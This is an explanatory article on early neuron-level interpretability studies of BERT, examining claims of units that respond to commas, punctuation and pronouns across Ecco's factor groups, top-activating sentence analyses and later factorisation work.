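# Neurons in BERT that respond to commas, punctuation and pronouns: what the early neuron-level studies found

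## What counts as a neuron in BERT

BERT is a language model that researchers at Google released in 2018. It turns each word or word fragment in a text into a list of numbers, which other programs can use to classify sentences, label words or find answers to questions. It computes these numbers through tens of thousands of intermediate units. From about 2018 to 2023, several research groups examined these units one at a time or in small groups, and some reported units that respond to commas, punctuation in general, pronouns or other grammatical categories. In the best-known example, Alammar (2021) used the visualisation library *Ecco* to show groups of units that become active together. One of these groups seems to track pronouns.

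People cite reports of BERT neurons that respond to commas, punctuation or pronouns as evidence that the units inside its feed-forward sublayers hold interpretable features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is a comma". The strength of this evidence depends first on which units the researchers measured, because "neuron" had two meanings in this literature.

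### From text to vectors

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described two sizes of BERT. Most of the neuron studies used the smaller one, BERT-base, which has 110 million parameters. Its input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. A common word is one token, a rare word is split into several, and a comma is always a token by itself. For each token, BERT adds three learned vectors of 768 numbers: one for the token's identity, one for its position, and one for whether it belongs to the first or second of two stretches of text. Two commas in the same stretch therefore start with vectors that differ only in the position part.

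The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens by computing, for each token, weighted averages over the whole sequence in 12 parallel "heads". OpenAI's first GPT, a model of the same size, could not use tokens to the right. The feed-forward sublayer transforms each token's vector separately, with the same weights at every position. Each layer outputs one vector of 768 numbers per token, which researchers call the hidden state.

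Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. In the main task, the model predicted a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens from their context. Of these tokens, 80% were replaced with a mask symbol, 10% with a random token, and 10% were left unchanged. The model was also trained to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text.

This way of training makes it harder to identify a comma neuron. A neuron could respond because the token at its position is a comma, or because the token is a mask and the context makes a comma likely. Representing both properties helps BERT during training, because it has to predict masked commas as well as selected tokens that were left unchanged. Researchers cannot tell the two kinds of neuron apart if they run only unmasked text through the model.

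### Feed-forward neurons and hidden-state dimensions

The feed-forward sublayer computes

FFN(x) = W2·GELU(W1·x + b1) + b2

where x is the 768-number vector of one token after attention. The matrix W1 has 3,072 rows of 768 weights. Multiplying x by it gives 3,072 weighted sums, one per row, and b1 adds a constant to each. GELU, the activation function, then acts on each of the 3,072 numbers separately. GELU(z) is z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, so an input of 3 comes out at about 3.00, an input of 1 at 0.84, an input of −1 at −0.16 and an input of −3 at almost exactly zero. The matrix W2 turns the 3,072 results back into 768 numbers, and b2 adds a last constant to each of those.

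A feed-forward neuron is one of the 3,072 units in the middle. Its activation, the number it takes for a given token in a given text, is GELU(w·x + b), with w its own row of W1 and b its own entry in b1. The row determines what the neuron responds to. Its column of W2 determines what effect the response has, because the sublayer adds that column, scaled by the activation, to its output. BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 feed-forward neurons. Alammar measured units of this kind, after the GELU step, and pointed out that the feed-forward sublayer often holds two-thirds of a layer's parameters. (One diagram in the Ecco paper lists 18,432 neurons, which is the total for six layers of this width and not for BERT-base's twelve.)

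A hidden-state dimension is one of the 768 coordinates of the vector that a layer outputs for a token. The layer computes this vector by adding the feed-forward sublayer's output to its input and normalising the sum. Each coordinate therefore mixes contributions from all 3,072 neurons of that layer and from the earlier layers. BERT-base has twelve layers plus an embedding layer, so it has 13 × 768 = 9,984 of these dimensions.

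Many early papers also called these dimensions neurons. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) defines a neuron in a footnote as one dimension of a representation, even where that representation is the output of a whole transformer block, and counts 9,984 of them in BERT. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) counts neurons the same way. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron even more broadly, as a single dimension of the output of any component, so a BERT layer has 768 neurons and an attention head has 64.

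This overlap has misled at least one specialist. Vijayakumar's 2022 survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, was meant to cover only work on feed-forward activations, and it says that Durrani and colleagues trained their classifier on those activations. The count of 9,984 neurons rules that out. The survey also covers two other BERT studies, only one of which examined feed-forward units. Dai and colleagues (2021) looked for "knowledge neurons", feed-forward units that contribute to the recall of a fact. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activate single coordinates of BERT's final-layer output.

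| Study | Unit measured | What the researchers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Alammar | Feed-forward neurons, with hidden states for comparison | Shared patterns of activity; parts of speech |
| Dai and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons | Recall of facts |
| Durrani and colleagues | Hidden-state dimensions | Parts of speech, syntax, semantic tags |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Hidden-state dimensions | Redundancy |
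| Bolukbasi and colleagues | Hidden-state dimensions, final layer | Patterns in the most activating sentences |

So a good part of the evidence cited for interpretable neurons in BERT is about the 9,984 hidden-state dimensions and only indirectly about the 36,864 units in the feed-forward sublayers.

### Why a feature might line up with a single unit

In theory, we can expect more from feed-forward neurons because GELU acts on each unit separately. Suppose two of the weighted sums in a feed-forward sublayer are 3 and −3, where the first measures evidence that a token is a comma and the second measures evidence that it is a pronoun. GELU leaves the 3 almost unchanged and reduces the −3 to almost 0. If we first rotate the two axes by 45 degrees, each axis measures a mixture of comma and pronoun evidence, and the same point has the coordinates 4.24 and 0. GELU leaves both numbers almost unchanged,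 so rotating back gives about 3 and −3, with the negative pronoun evidence still present. Because the choice of axes changes the result, training can favour some axes over others.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call axes of this kind a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for units in such a basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) provides some experimental support, using networks with activation functions whose special directions could be rotated away from the ordinary coordinate axes. It identifies the form of the activation function as a direct cause of representations aligning with those directions.

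The activation function encourages features to align with individual neurons but does not guarantee it, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues stress. A neuron that responds to a single feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. They found both kinds in their small artificial networks but judged monosemantic neurons to be rare in large language models. They attribute polysemantic neurons to superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. The activation function therefore makes it sensible to ask whether a given feed-forward neuron is a comma neuron, but does not make it likely that the neuron is one.

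It is hard to find even a reason why a single hidden-state dimension should track a recognisable feature. Other parts of the model read the hidden state through weight matrices, which can combine its coordinates in any way. One could multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix R, fold the inverse of R into every matrix that reads it, and get the same outputs from different coordinates. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) formalises this argument for an idealised class of networks. Two networks in that class can compute the same function even though no coordinate of one is a rescaled copy of any coordinate of the other. If BERT were such a network, a hidden-state dimension that tracked commas would be an accident of one training run.

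Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found evidence that the coordinates of hidden states are not arbitrary in a model with 200 million parameters. If they were, each feature should spread thinly over all of them, and the values within a hidden state should follow a bell curve. Instead, a few coordinates took extreme values, and the effect vanished when the researchers measured the same vectors along randomly rotated axes. Layer normalisation treats coordinates slightly differently from one another, but the effect remained when they used a version without that property. Numerical rounding did not explain it either. The remaining possible cause was Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, trained small language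 models with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam, and the special coordinates did not appear. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT with Adam, so its hidden-state dimensions may well have some special status too.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested how useful the original hidden-state axes are for finding interpretable features in 12 language models, not including BERT. For each linguistic property, they found the hidden-state dimension that correlated best with it, measured the correlation on fresh data, and did the same after rotating the axes at random. The original axes did better for all five types of property, from word endings to emotional tone, but by only 0.018 to 0.054 in correlation on average. The best rotation the researchers could find did far better than the original axes in every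 model. They therefore call the original axes "partially canonical".

I would be careful about carrying the result over to commas, though.

The team averaged activations over all the tokens in a sentence or over the tokens of a single target word, and the properties they studied did not include the presence of a punctuation mark. They could therefore have missed a dimension that activated strongly on individual commas.

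### The expectation from recurrent networks

Researchers had reason to hope for interpretable neurons in BERT because earlier language models had them. These models were recurrent networks that read text one character at a time and carried a memory from each step to the next. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained such networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured the text by the value of single memory cells. One cell's value started high at the beginning of each line and fell until the line break, as a line-length counter would. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. Others responded to comments in the code, the condition after an "if", or the depth of indentation.

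Two years later, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described a now-famous unit in a language model that followed sentiment. The researchers trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, with no labels for whether a review was favourable. A simple threshold on the unit's value sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. When the researchers fixed the unit's value while the network wrote new reviews, the reviews were generally favourable if the value was positive and unfavourable if it was negative.

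Both networks update their memory cells element by element, with a separate gate for each cell, so the argument about privileged axes applies to these cells much as it does to feed-forward neurons. It does not apply to the hidden-state dimensions of BERT, which many researchers studied next.

### Three tests for a comma neuron

The two recurrent studies also differ in how much they establish. Coloured text shows that a cell's value correlates with quotation marks in the passages displayed. It doesn't show how often the cell activates elsewhere, how many quotations it misses, or whether the network's predictions depend on it. Any claim to have found a comma neuron in BERT can have the same gaps, so these three questions need to be answered separately.

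Activations are continuous, so testing whether a neuron fires only on commas requires a threshold for "firing". The measure is the share of tokens above that threshold that are commas. The other tokens above it also matter, because a neuron that fires on commas and semicolons may respond to one feature, a pause within a sentence, while one that fires on commas and surnames is polysemantic.

A neuron that fires almost only on commas may still miss most of them. Suppose a text has 500 commas and the neuron exceeds its threshold on 100 tokens, 99 of them commas. It misses about four in five commas, perhaps because it responds only to those in lists or near the start of a text. Top-activating examples, the texts on which a neuron takes its highest values, cannot reveal this because the missed commas never appear among them.

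Even a close correlation between a neuron's activity and a feature of the text does not show that the model uses that activity. Sajjad and colleagues point out that searching a corpus for what activates a neuron, or training a classifier on its values, identifies information that is present without showing how important it is to the model's output. Ablation tests that importance directly by setting the neuron to zero or another fixed value and observing what changes. Radford and colleagues did something close to this when they fixed the value of the sentiment unit. The difference between information being present and being used matters especially for commas, because the vector that enters the first layer already contains the token's identity. A neuron could pick up that identity, fire on every comma and nothing else, and still contribute little to any prediction BERT makes.

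## Groups of neurons that fire on commas and pronouns

The comma finding comes from a two-sentence picture caption in the README of the Ecco software library. According to the caption, one group of BERT neurons usually fires on commas and other punctuation, and other groups usually fire on pronouns. The picture shows coloured line graphs beside a passage of text, and its alt text describes the lines as the activity of BERT neuron groups. The caption does not give the layer, the number of groups, the neurons in each group or the source of the passage.

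Alammar presented the method behind the picture in two publications. The web article *Interfaces for Explaining Transformer Language Models* (2020) includes interactive graphs. The 2021 paper was published as a software demonstration at a computational linguistics conference and mostly describes the library's features. The paper's one example of the method shows a pronoun group but no comma group, so the evidence for the comma group is the README's picture.

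### How Ecco finds groups of neurons

BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, too many to inspect one by one. Ecco's *NMF* documentation also advises against inspecting them directly because they fire sparsely and there is a lot of redundancy among them. Ecco therefore uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) to summarise the activity of thousands of neurons as a small number of factors. Each factor is a pattern of activity across the tokens of a text, shared by a weighted group of neurons.

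A researcher first runs a text through the model and records the activation of every feed-forward neuron at every token. The activations form a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token. For one layer of BERT-base and a text of 200 tokens, A has 3,072 rows and 200 columns. The researcher can also stack the rows of several layers, which lets one factor combine neurons from the bottom and the top of the model.

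Ecco can generate text only with models like GPT-2, according to its *Language Model* documentation, so researchers have to supply the whole text for BERT. A BERT factor therefore always describes how neurons respond to tokens in that text. If none of the tokens is masked, researchers cannot tell from the factor whether its neurons detect commas or predict them.

NMF does not accept negative entries in A, and GELU produces some, so Ecco sets them all to zero. This changes each entry very little, because GELU never falls below about −0.17. It does erase the difference between a neuron at −0.17 and one at 0, and the loss could add up if many neurons are slightly negative at the same token.

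The researcher also chooses the number of factors, which is ten by default. The algorithm then looks for two matrices without negative entries, W and H, that minimise

‖A − WH‖²

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and the corresponding entries of WH. W has one row per neuron and one column per factor, and is unrelated to the model's weight matrices W1 and W2. H has one row per factor and one column per token. The algorithm starts with random numbers in W and H and improves them over repeated rounds, up to 500 in Ecco. (Ecco's code first transposes A, which swaps the roles of W and H but doesn't change the problem.) With 3,072 neurons, 200 tokens and ten factors, W and H together contain 32,720 numbers, compared with 614,400 in A.

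Each row of H gives one factor's activity over the text, and the corresponding column of W gives how strongly each neuron belongs to that factor. Because neither matrix has negative entries, factors can only add to one another. Principal component analysis allows negative numbers, so it could return a component that is high on pronouns and negative on commas, which is harder to interpret.

### A worked example

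In a hypothetical example, the five tokens of "She left , he stayed" have a comma factor H1 = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and a pronoun factor H2 = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0). Each neuron's row of A is its comma weight times H1 plus its pronoun weight times H2. A neuron with a weight of 1 on both factors therefore has the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) + (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (1, 0, 1, 1, 0).

| Neuron | Comma weight | Pronoun weight | She | left | , | he | stayed |
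|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The comma factor is active only on the comma, but the fourth neuron, which belongs to it, fires just as strongly on "She" and "he". A factor that responds only to commas therefore does not prove that any single neuron does. To find such a neuron, a researcher has to identify the neurons with large weights for the comma factor in W and check the activations of each. Ecco displays only H, which shows when a group is active but not which neurons are in it or how many there are.

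No other factors fit this example, apart from changes in order and scale, because neurons 1 to 3 each belong to a single factor. Without such neurons, more than one set of factors can fit. Suppose a layer had just two neurons, with weights (1, 1) and (2, 1). Their activations would be (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 2, 1, 0). The comma and pronoun factors reproduce these rows exactly, but the rows can also serve as the factors, and then both factors mix commas with pronouns. Both solutions have an error of zero, so the random starting point may decide which one the algorithm returns. Ecco always uses the same random start, which makes a result repeatable but doesn't show whether another start would have given the same groups.

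The number of factors, which the researcher picks beforehand, also affects whether the display contains a comma group or a pronoun group. With only one factor for the four neurons in the table, the best fit is about (1, 0, 0.14, 1, 0), a pronoun pattern with a trace of the comma. The comma's weight is small because the third neuron has the largest activations, and large activations dominate a squared error. With three factors, "She" and "he" can have one each, and the fit is still exact.

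### The published figure

In the 2021 paper's example, Alammar extracted ten factors from the activations of a model's first layer (layer 0) in response to a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. Each factor has a small line graph showing its activity across the tokens. When the reader points at a graph, the display colours the passage by that factor's activity, with darker colours for higher values. The figure highlights factor 5, which Alammar says "seems to correlate with pronouns".

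Three other factors are most active at the beginning, the middle and the end of the passage. Alammar takes them as a sign that some neurons are sensitive to a token's position. This is plausible in a first layer, since the model adds the position vectors just before it. But the opening of a passage also differs from its ending in vocabulary, so a single passage cannot show whether the neurons respond to position or to words. Moving the same sentences to another place in the text would help separate the two explanations.

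The figure probably does not show BERT. Its caption doesn't name a model and refers readers to the 2020 article for the live version. In that article, Alammar described Ecco as a tool for GPT-based models. The diagram printed next to the figure has 18,432 neurons, which fits DistilGPT2, a six-layer reduced version of GPT-2, but not BERT-base. DistilGPT2 is also the example in Ecco's documentation of the factorisation ("18,000+ neurons"), where a code comment attributes the negative activations to GPT-2's use of GELU.

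This evidence is not conclusive. DistilBERT, a reduced BERT, has six layers of the same width, and Alammar used a distilled BERT for a different figure in the paper. The diagram may also be just a general illustration. A GPT-2-family model is still the most likely candidate, and BERT-base is unlikely. If that is right, the paper's pronoun factor provides little evidence about BERT, and the README's caption is the source for both halves of the BERT claim. The caption isn't implausible, because Ecco could record and factorise BERT's activations by the time of the 2021 paper.

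### How much one passage can show

Unlike a list of top-activating examples, the display covers every token of the passage, so a reader can see which pronouns a factor misses and which other words it responds to. Alammar did not publish counts of either, though, and a single passage contains few cases.

*Notes from Underground* has a first-person narrator who often says "I", so a factor that responded only to "I" would look much like a pronoun factor. A passage with many other pronouns, such as "they", "her" and "us", would distinguish the two.

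It is also easy to look at ten curves and then find a meaning for one of them. Words fall into dozens of categories, by grammar, topic, frequency or position, and a curve that matches any of them will seem meaningful. The usual safeguard is to run the same text through a baseline model with random, untrained weights, factorise its activations, and see how many factors look equally meaningful. Alammar reported no such baseline.

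The untrained baseline matters most in the first layer. The vectors for commas entering this layer differ mainly in their position embeddings, and they remain similar after attention mixes in some context. A neuron with random weights will therefore tend to respond similarly to all commas, and among 3,072 such neurons, some will respond strongly by chance. NMF could group these neurons into a comma factor, so even an untrained network might well have a comma group.

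That argument does not apply to pronouns, or to punctuation in general. In an untrained model, "he" and "she" have unrelated vectors, as do the comma and the full stop, so a group that covers a whole category is better evidence of learning. But that learning may have happened in the input vectors, which training also changes. If training has moved the vectors of pronouns close together, first-layer neurons can respond to all of them simply because the vectors are similar. Factorising the input vectors would show how much of the pattern was already there.

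Alammar's probing of BERT suggests that word identity is easy to read from the first layer. A classifier given only first-layer feed-forward activations could learn arbitrary labels attached to words with about 81% accuracy, compared with about 51% for the last layer. This is a reason to give less weight to a comma group from the first layer, but the README does not specify which layer its groups come from.

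The pictures also don't show whether the model uses these groups, because Alammar did not switch off their neurons to see whether any prediction changed. Citing Leavitt and Morcos (2020), he wrote that visualisation helps to build intuitions and that researchers should treat it as a starting point for "testable and falsifiable hypotheses". A researcher could test whether the comma group responds specifically to commas by taking the twenty neurons with the largest weights in the factor, running new texts through BERT, and counting how often each neuron fires on a comma and how often on something else. The same counts from an untrained BERT would provide a comparison.

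### Later factorisations of feed-forward activations

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) later ran some of these tests on other models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, factorising the feed-forward activations of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. (Yun and colleagues had applied a related method to transformers in 2021, but to hidden states.) Shafran's team used semi-non-negative factorisation, which allows negative entries in W and A but still not in H. Many newer models multiply the output of the activation function by a second number that can be negative, so their negative activations can be large. Setting these to zero, as Ecco does, would discard much of the signal. The team also kept only the small percentage of weights furthest from zero in each column of W, so that each factor picks out a limited group of neurons.

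The team tested the factors on new text. For each factor, the language model GPT-4o-mini read the passages where the factor was most active and described what they had in common. The team then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones, and measured how closely the activations in each sentence matched the factor's neuron weights. More than three-quarters of the factors matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. This is stronger evidence than a single coloured passage, but the test is easy to pass. A factor only has to match sentences about its concept better than unrelated ones, so it can pass even if it also responds to many other things.

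Scores were comparatively high in the first layer of Llama and GPT-2. Shafran and colleagues suggest that activations there have passed through less attention, so they mix fewer concepts and are easier to decompose. By the same reasoning, a clean pronoun factor would be less surprising in layer 0 than in the middle of a model.

A second experiment tested whether the factors affect what a model writes. The researchers gave the model the opening "I think that", amplified one factor while it continued the sentence, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the results for fluency and for how well they expressed the factor's concept. They sampled eight continuations at each of seven strengths, for both the factor and its negative, making 112 in all. The factors steered the text better than the features of sparse autoencoders, a form of dictionary learning, and often as well as directions computed from labelled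 examples. People also did 50 of the ratings, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with GPT-4o-mini's. The published score for each factor is its best over all strengths and signs, so it measures how well the factor can steer at its best setting.

The same study found real neurons that behave like the fourth neuron in the worked example. Seven factors, one for each day of the week, shared a core of neurons, and each also had some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers amplified these sets separately and measured the change in the model's scores for the day names. Amplifying the shared core raised the scores for all seven names by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Amplifying the neurons that belonged only to Thursday raised the score for "Thursday" by 4.5 points and lowered the scores for every other day except "Wednesday", which rose by 0.6. A core neuron fires on Mondays, but it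 would be a mistake to call it a Monday neuron, because the factors for the other six days share it.

Factors also merge into broader ones when there are fewer of them. Shafran and colleagues factorised the factors, allowing fewer each time, and saw separate days combine into groups such as the weekend and then into days in general. JavaScript and Python combined into programming. A pronoun factor in BERT might similarly split into subject pronouns and possessives if a researcher used thirty factors instead of Ecco's default of ten. No single number of groups is correct, so "the pronoun group" describes the neurons at one level of detail.

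This work makes it more credible that factorisation can find groups of feed-forward neurons that have a recognisable meaning and affect the output. It doesn't confirm Ecco's groups, because the researchers didn't study BERT. They also used at most 400 factors and left open whether the method works with thousands.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) uses the method to remove knowledge of a concept from language models. The procedure factorises each layer's feed-forward activations on sentences about the concept together with a comparison set, identifies the factors specific to the concept, and edits the feed-forward weights to erase them. It also changes the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token's identity at the input. Erasing commas from BERT would require both edits too. Deleting a group of comma neurons in the first layer would leave the comma's identity in its input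 vector, and because each sublayer adds its output to its input, later layers could still use that information.

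## The sentences that excite a BERT neuron most

Ecco's display covers a single passage. To see how a neuron responds across many texts, researchers can run a corpus through the model, keep the texts on which each neuron takes its highest values, and look for what those texts have in common. If a neuron's texts were all full of commas, it would be a candidate for a comma neuron.

The method is older than BERT. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Kádár and colleagues took the 20 five-word contexts that activated each neuron most and worked out by hand what they had in common. In 2019, Na and colleagues automated the search for common features. They split the top sentences into words and phrases, built artificial sentences around each one, and checked which of these activated the neuron. But the artificial sentences were often ungrammatical, and a neuron could be responding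 to their repetitiveness rather than to the word or phrase.

Two groups applied the method to hidden-state dimensions in BERT-base in 2021. One reported dimensions that respond to nouns, to tweets and to short sentences, and the other found that such patterns often change with the corpus.

### Ten thousand sentences for each dimension

Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, ran 82 million sentences through BERT. About 40 million came from books, about 40 million from English Wikipedia, and the rest from tweets, film reviews, newsgroup posts and news reports. For each sentence, they averaged every hidden-state dimension over all the tokens. They kept the 10,000 sentences with the highest averages for each of the 768 dimensions in each of the 12 layers.

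That makes 92 million entries, so the researchers used software to summarise them. A tagger labelled every word with its part of speech. A pattern-mining algorithm then searched each dimension's 10,000 sentences for recurring words, word sequences and tag sequences, allowing gaps. The researchers also counted how many sentences came from each source and how many had a positive or negative label. They named some of the dimensions by hand.

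| Name | Layer and dimension | Frequent words | What stood out in the top 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 3, 740 | william, john, robert | 91.7% nouns (27.7% in the whole corpus) |
| Verb | 6, 462 | going, got, help | 29.8% verbs (14.2% in the whole corpus) |
| Short sentence | 1, 169 | war, party, revolutionary | Average length 3.5 (18.9 in the whole corpus) |
| Social media | 6, 200 | lol, im, u | 82.2% from tweets (about 2% of the whole corpus) |
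| Positive | 7, 43 | chapter, love, welcome | 80.2% with a positive label |
| Science | 9, 705 | species, family, genus | 45.3% from science documents |

They also named a "United States" and an "Olympic" dimension. Some entries in the published table seem misplaced, since the word patterns for the Olympic dimension are "United States in" and "United States of". The last two percentages above are hard to interpret. The positive labels came from a collection of tweets, yet "chapter" is among the frequent words. The percentages may be based only on sentences that had a sentiment label.

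The noun and short-sentence dimensions look similar. The top sentences for the noun dimension have an average length of only 3.8, and the most frequent tag pattern for both dimensions is three proper nouns in a row. Many texts of three or four words are names or titles, so a dimension with high values on very short texts will also seem to respond to nouns.

Averaging over tokens makes this confusion more likely, because an average over few numbers varies more than an average over many. If tokens varied independently, the averages of four-token sentences would be spread about twice as widely as those of 19-token sentences, so short sentences would be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. Six of the eight named dimensions do have top sentences with an average length below nine.

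None of the eight is a comma or pronoun dimension, but the method could easily have missed one. Suppose a dimension took the value 5 on every comma and 0 on everything else. A 20-token sentence with one comma would average 0.25, and a four-token fragment with one comma would average 1.25. Short fragments would fill the top of the list, and the dimension might be named "short sentence". Oba and colleagues suggest that future work record the value at each token, which would remove the problem.

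The social media dimension's frequent word patterns include "I … my" and "I was", and the verb dimension's most frequent tag pattern starts with a personal pronoun. A researcher looking for pronoun neurons could have labelled either dimension as one.

Oba and colleagues also represented each dimension by the average word vector of its top sentences, sorted all 9,216 dimensions into 12 clusters, and checked how well the clusters matched BERT's 12 layers. The match was 15.9%, compared with 9.6% for a BERT whose weights they had randomised except for the word embeddings. Random guessing would give 8.3%. Pre-training therefore gave dimensions in the same layer somewhat similar top sentences, but the grouping is weak.

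A second comparison ranked the dimensions within each model by how strongly their top sentences favoured one part of speech. Dimensions in deeper layers tended to rank higher in the trained BERT, but layer made no difference in the randomised model. Since each model had its own ranking, this does not show that the trained dimensions were more selective overall. The researchers also did not name any dimensions of the randomised model, so we don't know whether it too has a "noun" dimension.

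In a direct comparison of the models for sentiment, pre-training increased the number of dimensions whose top sentences leaned towards one sentiment. Fine-tuning BERT to classify tweets as positive or negative increased it further, mainly in the deeper layers. We would expect fine-tuning to have this effect, since the labels used to measure the lean came from the same collection of tweets.

A much smaller corpus would have given nearly the same lists. When Oba and colleagues processed Wikipedia alone, 96% of the entries were final after the first two million sentences. A few dimensions, such as the United States one, kept getting new sentences after that. However, adding more text from the same source does not make up for leaving out other sources.

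### The same dimension in different corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) kept their sources separate. They used 624,712 texts from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They measured the 768 dimensions of the final layer at the special token that BERT places before every text, which researchers often use to represent the whole sentence.

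The paper's main example is dimension 221. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, they began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the dimension with confidence.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the ten sentences that most activated a dimension, the ten that most activated a random direction (a sum of all 768 dimensions with random weights), or ten sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set.

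| Sets of ten sentences | Number | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a dimension | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns among top sentences were real in the sense that random sentences rarely had them. But each dimension averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. It is unclear how many dimensions this average covers. Bolukbasi and colleagues write that they annotated 25 neurons, but 25 is the sum of the counts for the separate datasets, and only five of those are for Quora, so at most five neurons can have been annotated on all four.

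The random directions are a more serious problem for naming dimensions. They produced patterns as often as the real dimensions did, and the patterns were equally strong, covering about seven of the ten sentences in both cases. A pattern in a dimension's top sentences is therefore no evidence that the dimension has a special role.

The sample is too small to rule out a modest advantage for the original dimensions, whose true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. De Varda and colleagues later found a small advantage of this kind in other models. A dimension can also have several patterns without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that neurons can respond to several features when the features have non-overlapping directions that don't line up with the neurons.

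### Why almost any direction shows a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of BERT's 768-dimensional space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The Quora sentences furthest along a direction are therefore far from the sentences in the novels that are furthest along it.

This explains why the pattern changes. The second cause, which explains why there is a pattern at all, is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction are often a small group of related neighbours, and an annotator sees what they share. The researchers tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two matched better for directions with a pattern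 than for directions without one, with average scores of 0.026 and 0.010. Both scores are low on a scale that runs to 1, so the difference supports the explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for every pattern.

Annotators are the third cause. The most generous one recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest 0.56.

Unusual sentences also had a large influence on the top-ten lists. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places. One question, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was in the top ten for 56 different dimensions. Several dimensions had nested quotation marks in their top questions, so someone who looked at only one of these dimensions could have concluded that it was a quotation-mark neuron. The illusion remained whether the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10% of the sentences.

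The same paper contains better evidence for punctuation and pronouns, from a test that used all the sentences. The researchers sorted the sentences in each dataset by a dimension's value, divided them into five equal groups, and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of dimension-token pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs in single datasets, and for 1.9% in all four datasets, compared with about one pair in 13 million expected by chance.

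The double quotation mark had the most such dimensions, 125 of the 768. "It" had 80, "they" 78 and "she" 70. The comma is not among the twenty tokens with the highest counts. These relations hold across corpora, but each of the quotation mark's dimensions can also vary with the frequency of many other tokens, so they don't identify a quotation-mark neuron. The test also ignores how much a token's frequency changes. A token that appears in 10% of sentences in the lowest group and 12% in the highest passes if its frequency rises at every step.

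Bolukbasi's results also affect how we should read Oba and colleagues' list, because they pooled their corpora. If tweets have the highest values on a dimension, they fill its top 10,000, so the dimension looks like a social media detector and the list doesn't show what it responds to within Wikipedia.

Dataset dependence is a smaller problem for claims about commas than for claims about songs or stadiums, because commas occur in almost every kind of text. A true comma neuron should have commas at the top of its list in all four datasets. One pattern annotators recorded for the novels was "Short fragments separated by commas". From the novels alone, we couldn't tell whether the dimension behind a pattern like this responded to the commas, the fragments or a style of dialogue.

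Applying the results to feed-forward neurons also requires caution. The researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believed the illusion occurs there, but they did not measure the 3,072 units inside a feed-forward sublayer or the values at individual words.

### Principal components of feed-forward outputs

Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT*, adapted a procedure that Geva and colleagues had applied to feed-forward neurons in a GPT-style model. For 6,507 English sentences, they recorded the output of the feed-forward sublayer in layers 3, 6 and 11 at the root of the sentence, usually its main verb. They also recorded the output of the pooler, an extra layer that BERT applies at the end to the special sentence token.

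They do not state the vectors' width, but a feed-forward sublayer outputs 768 numbers, so they too almost certainly did not measure the 3,072 neurons inside it.

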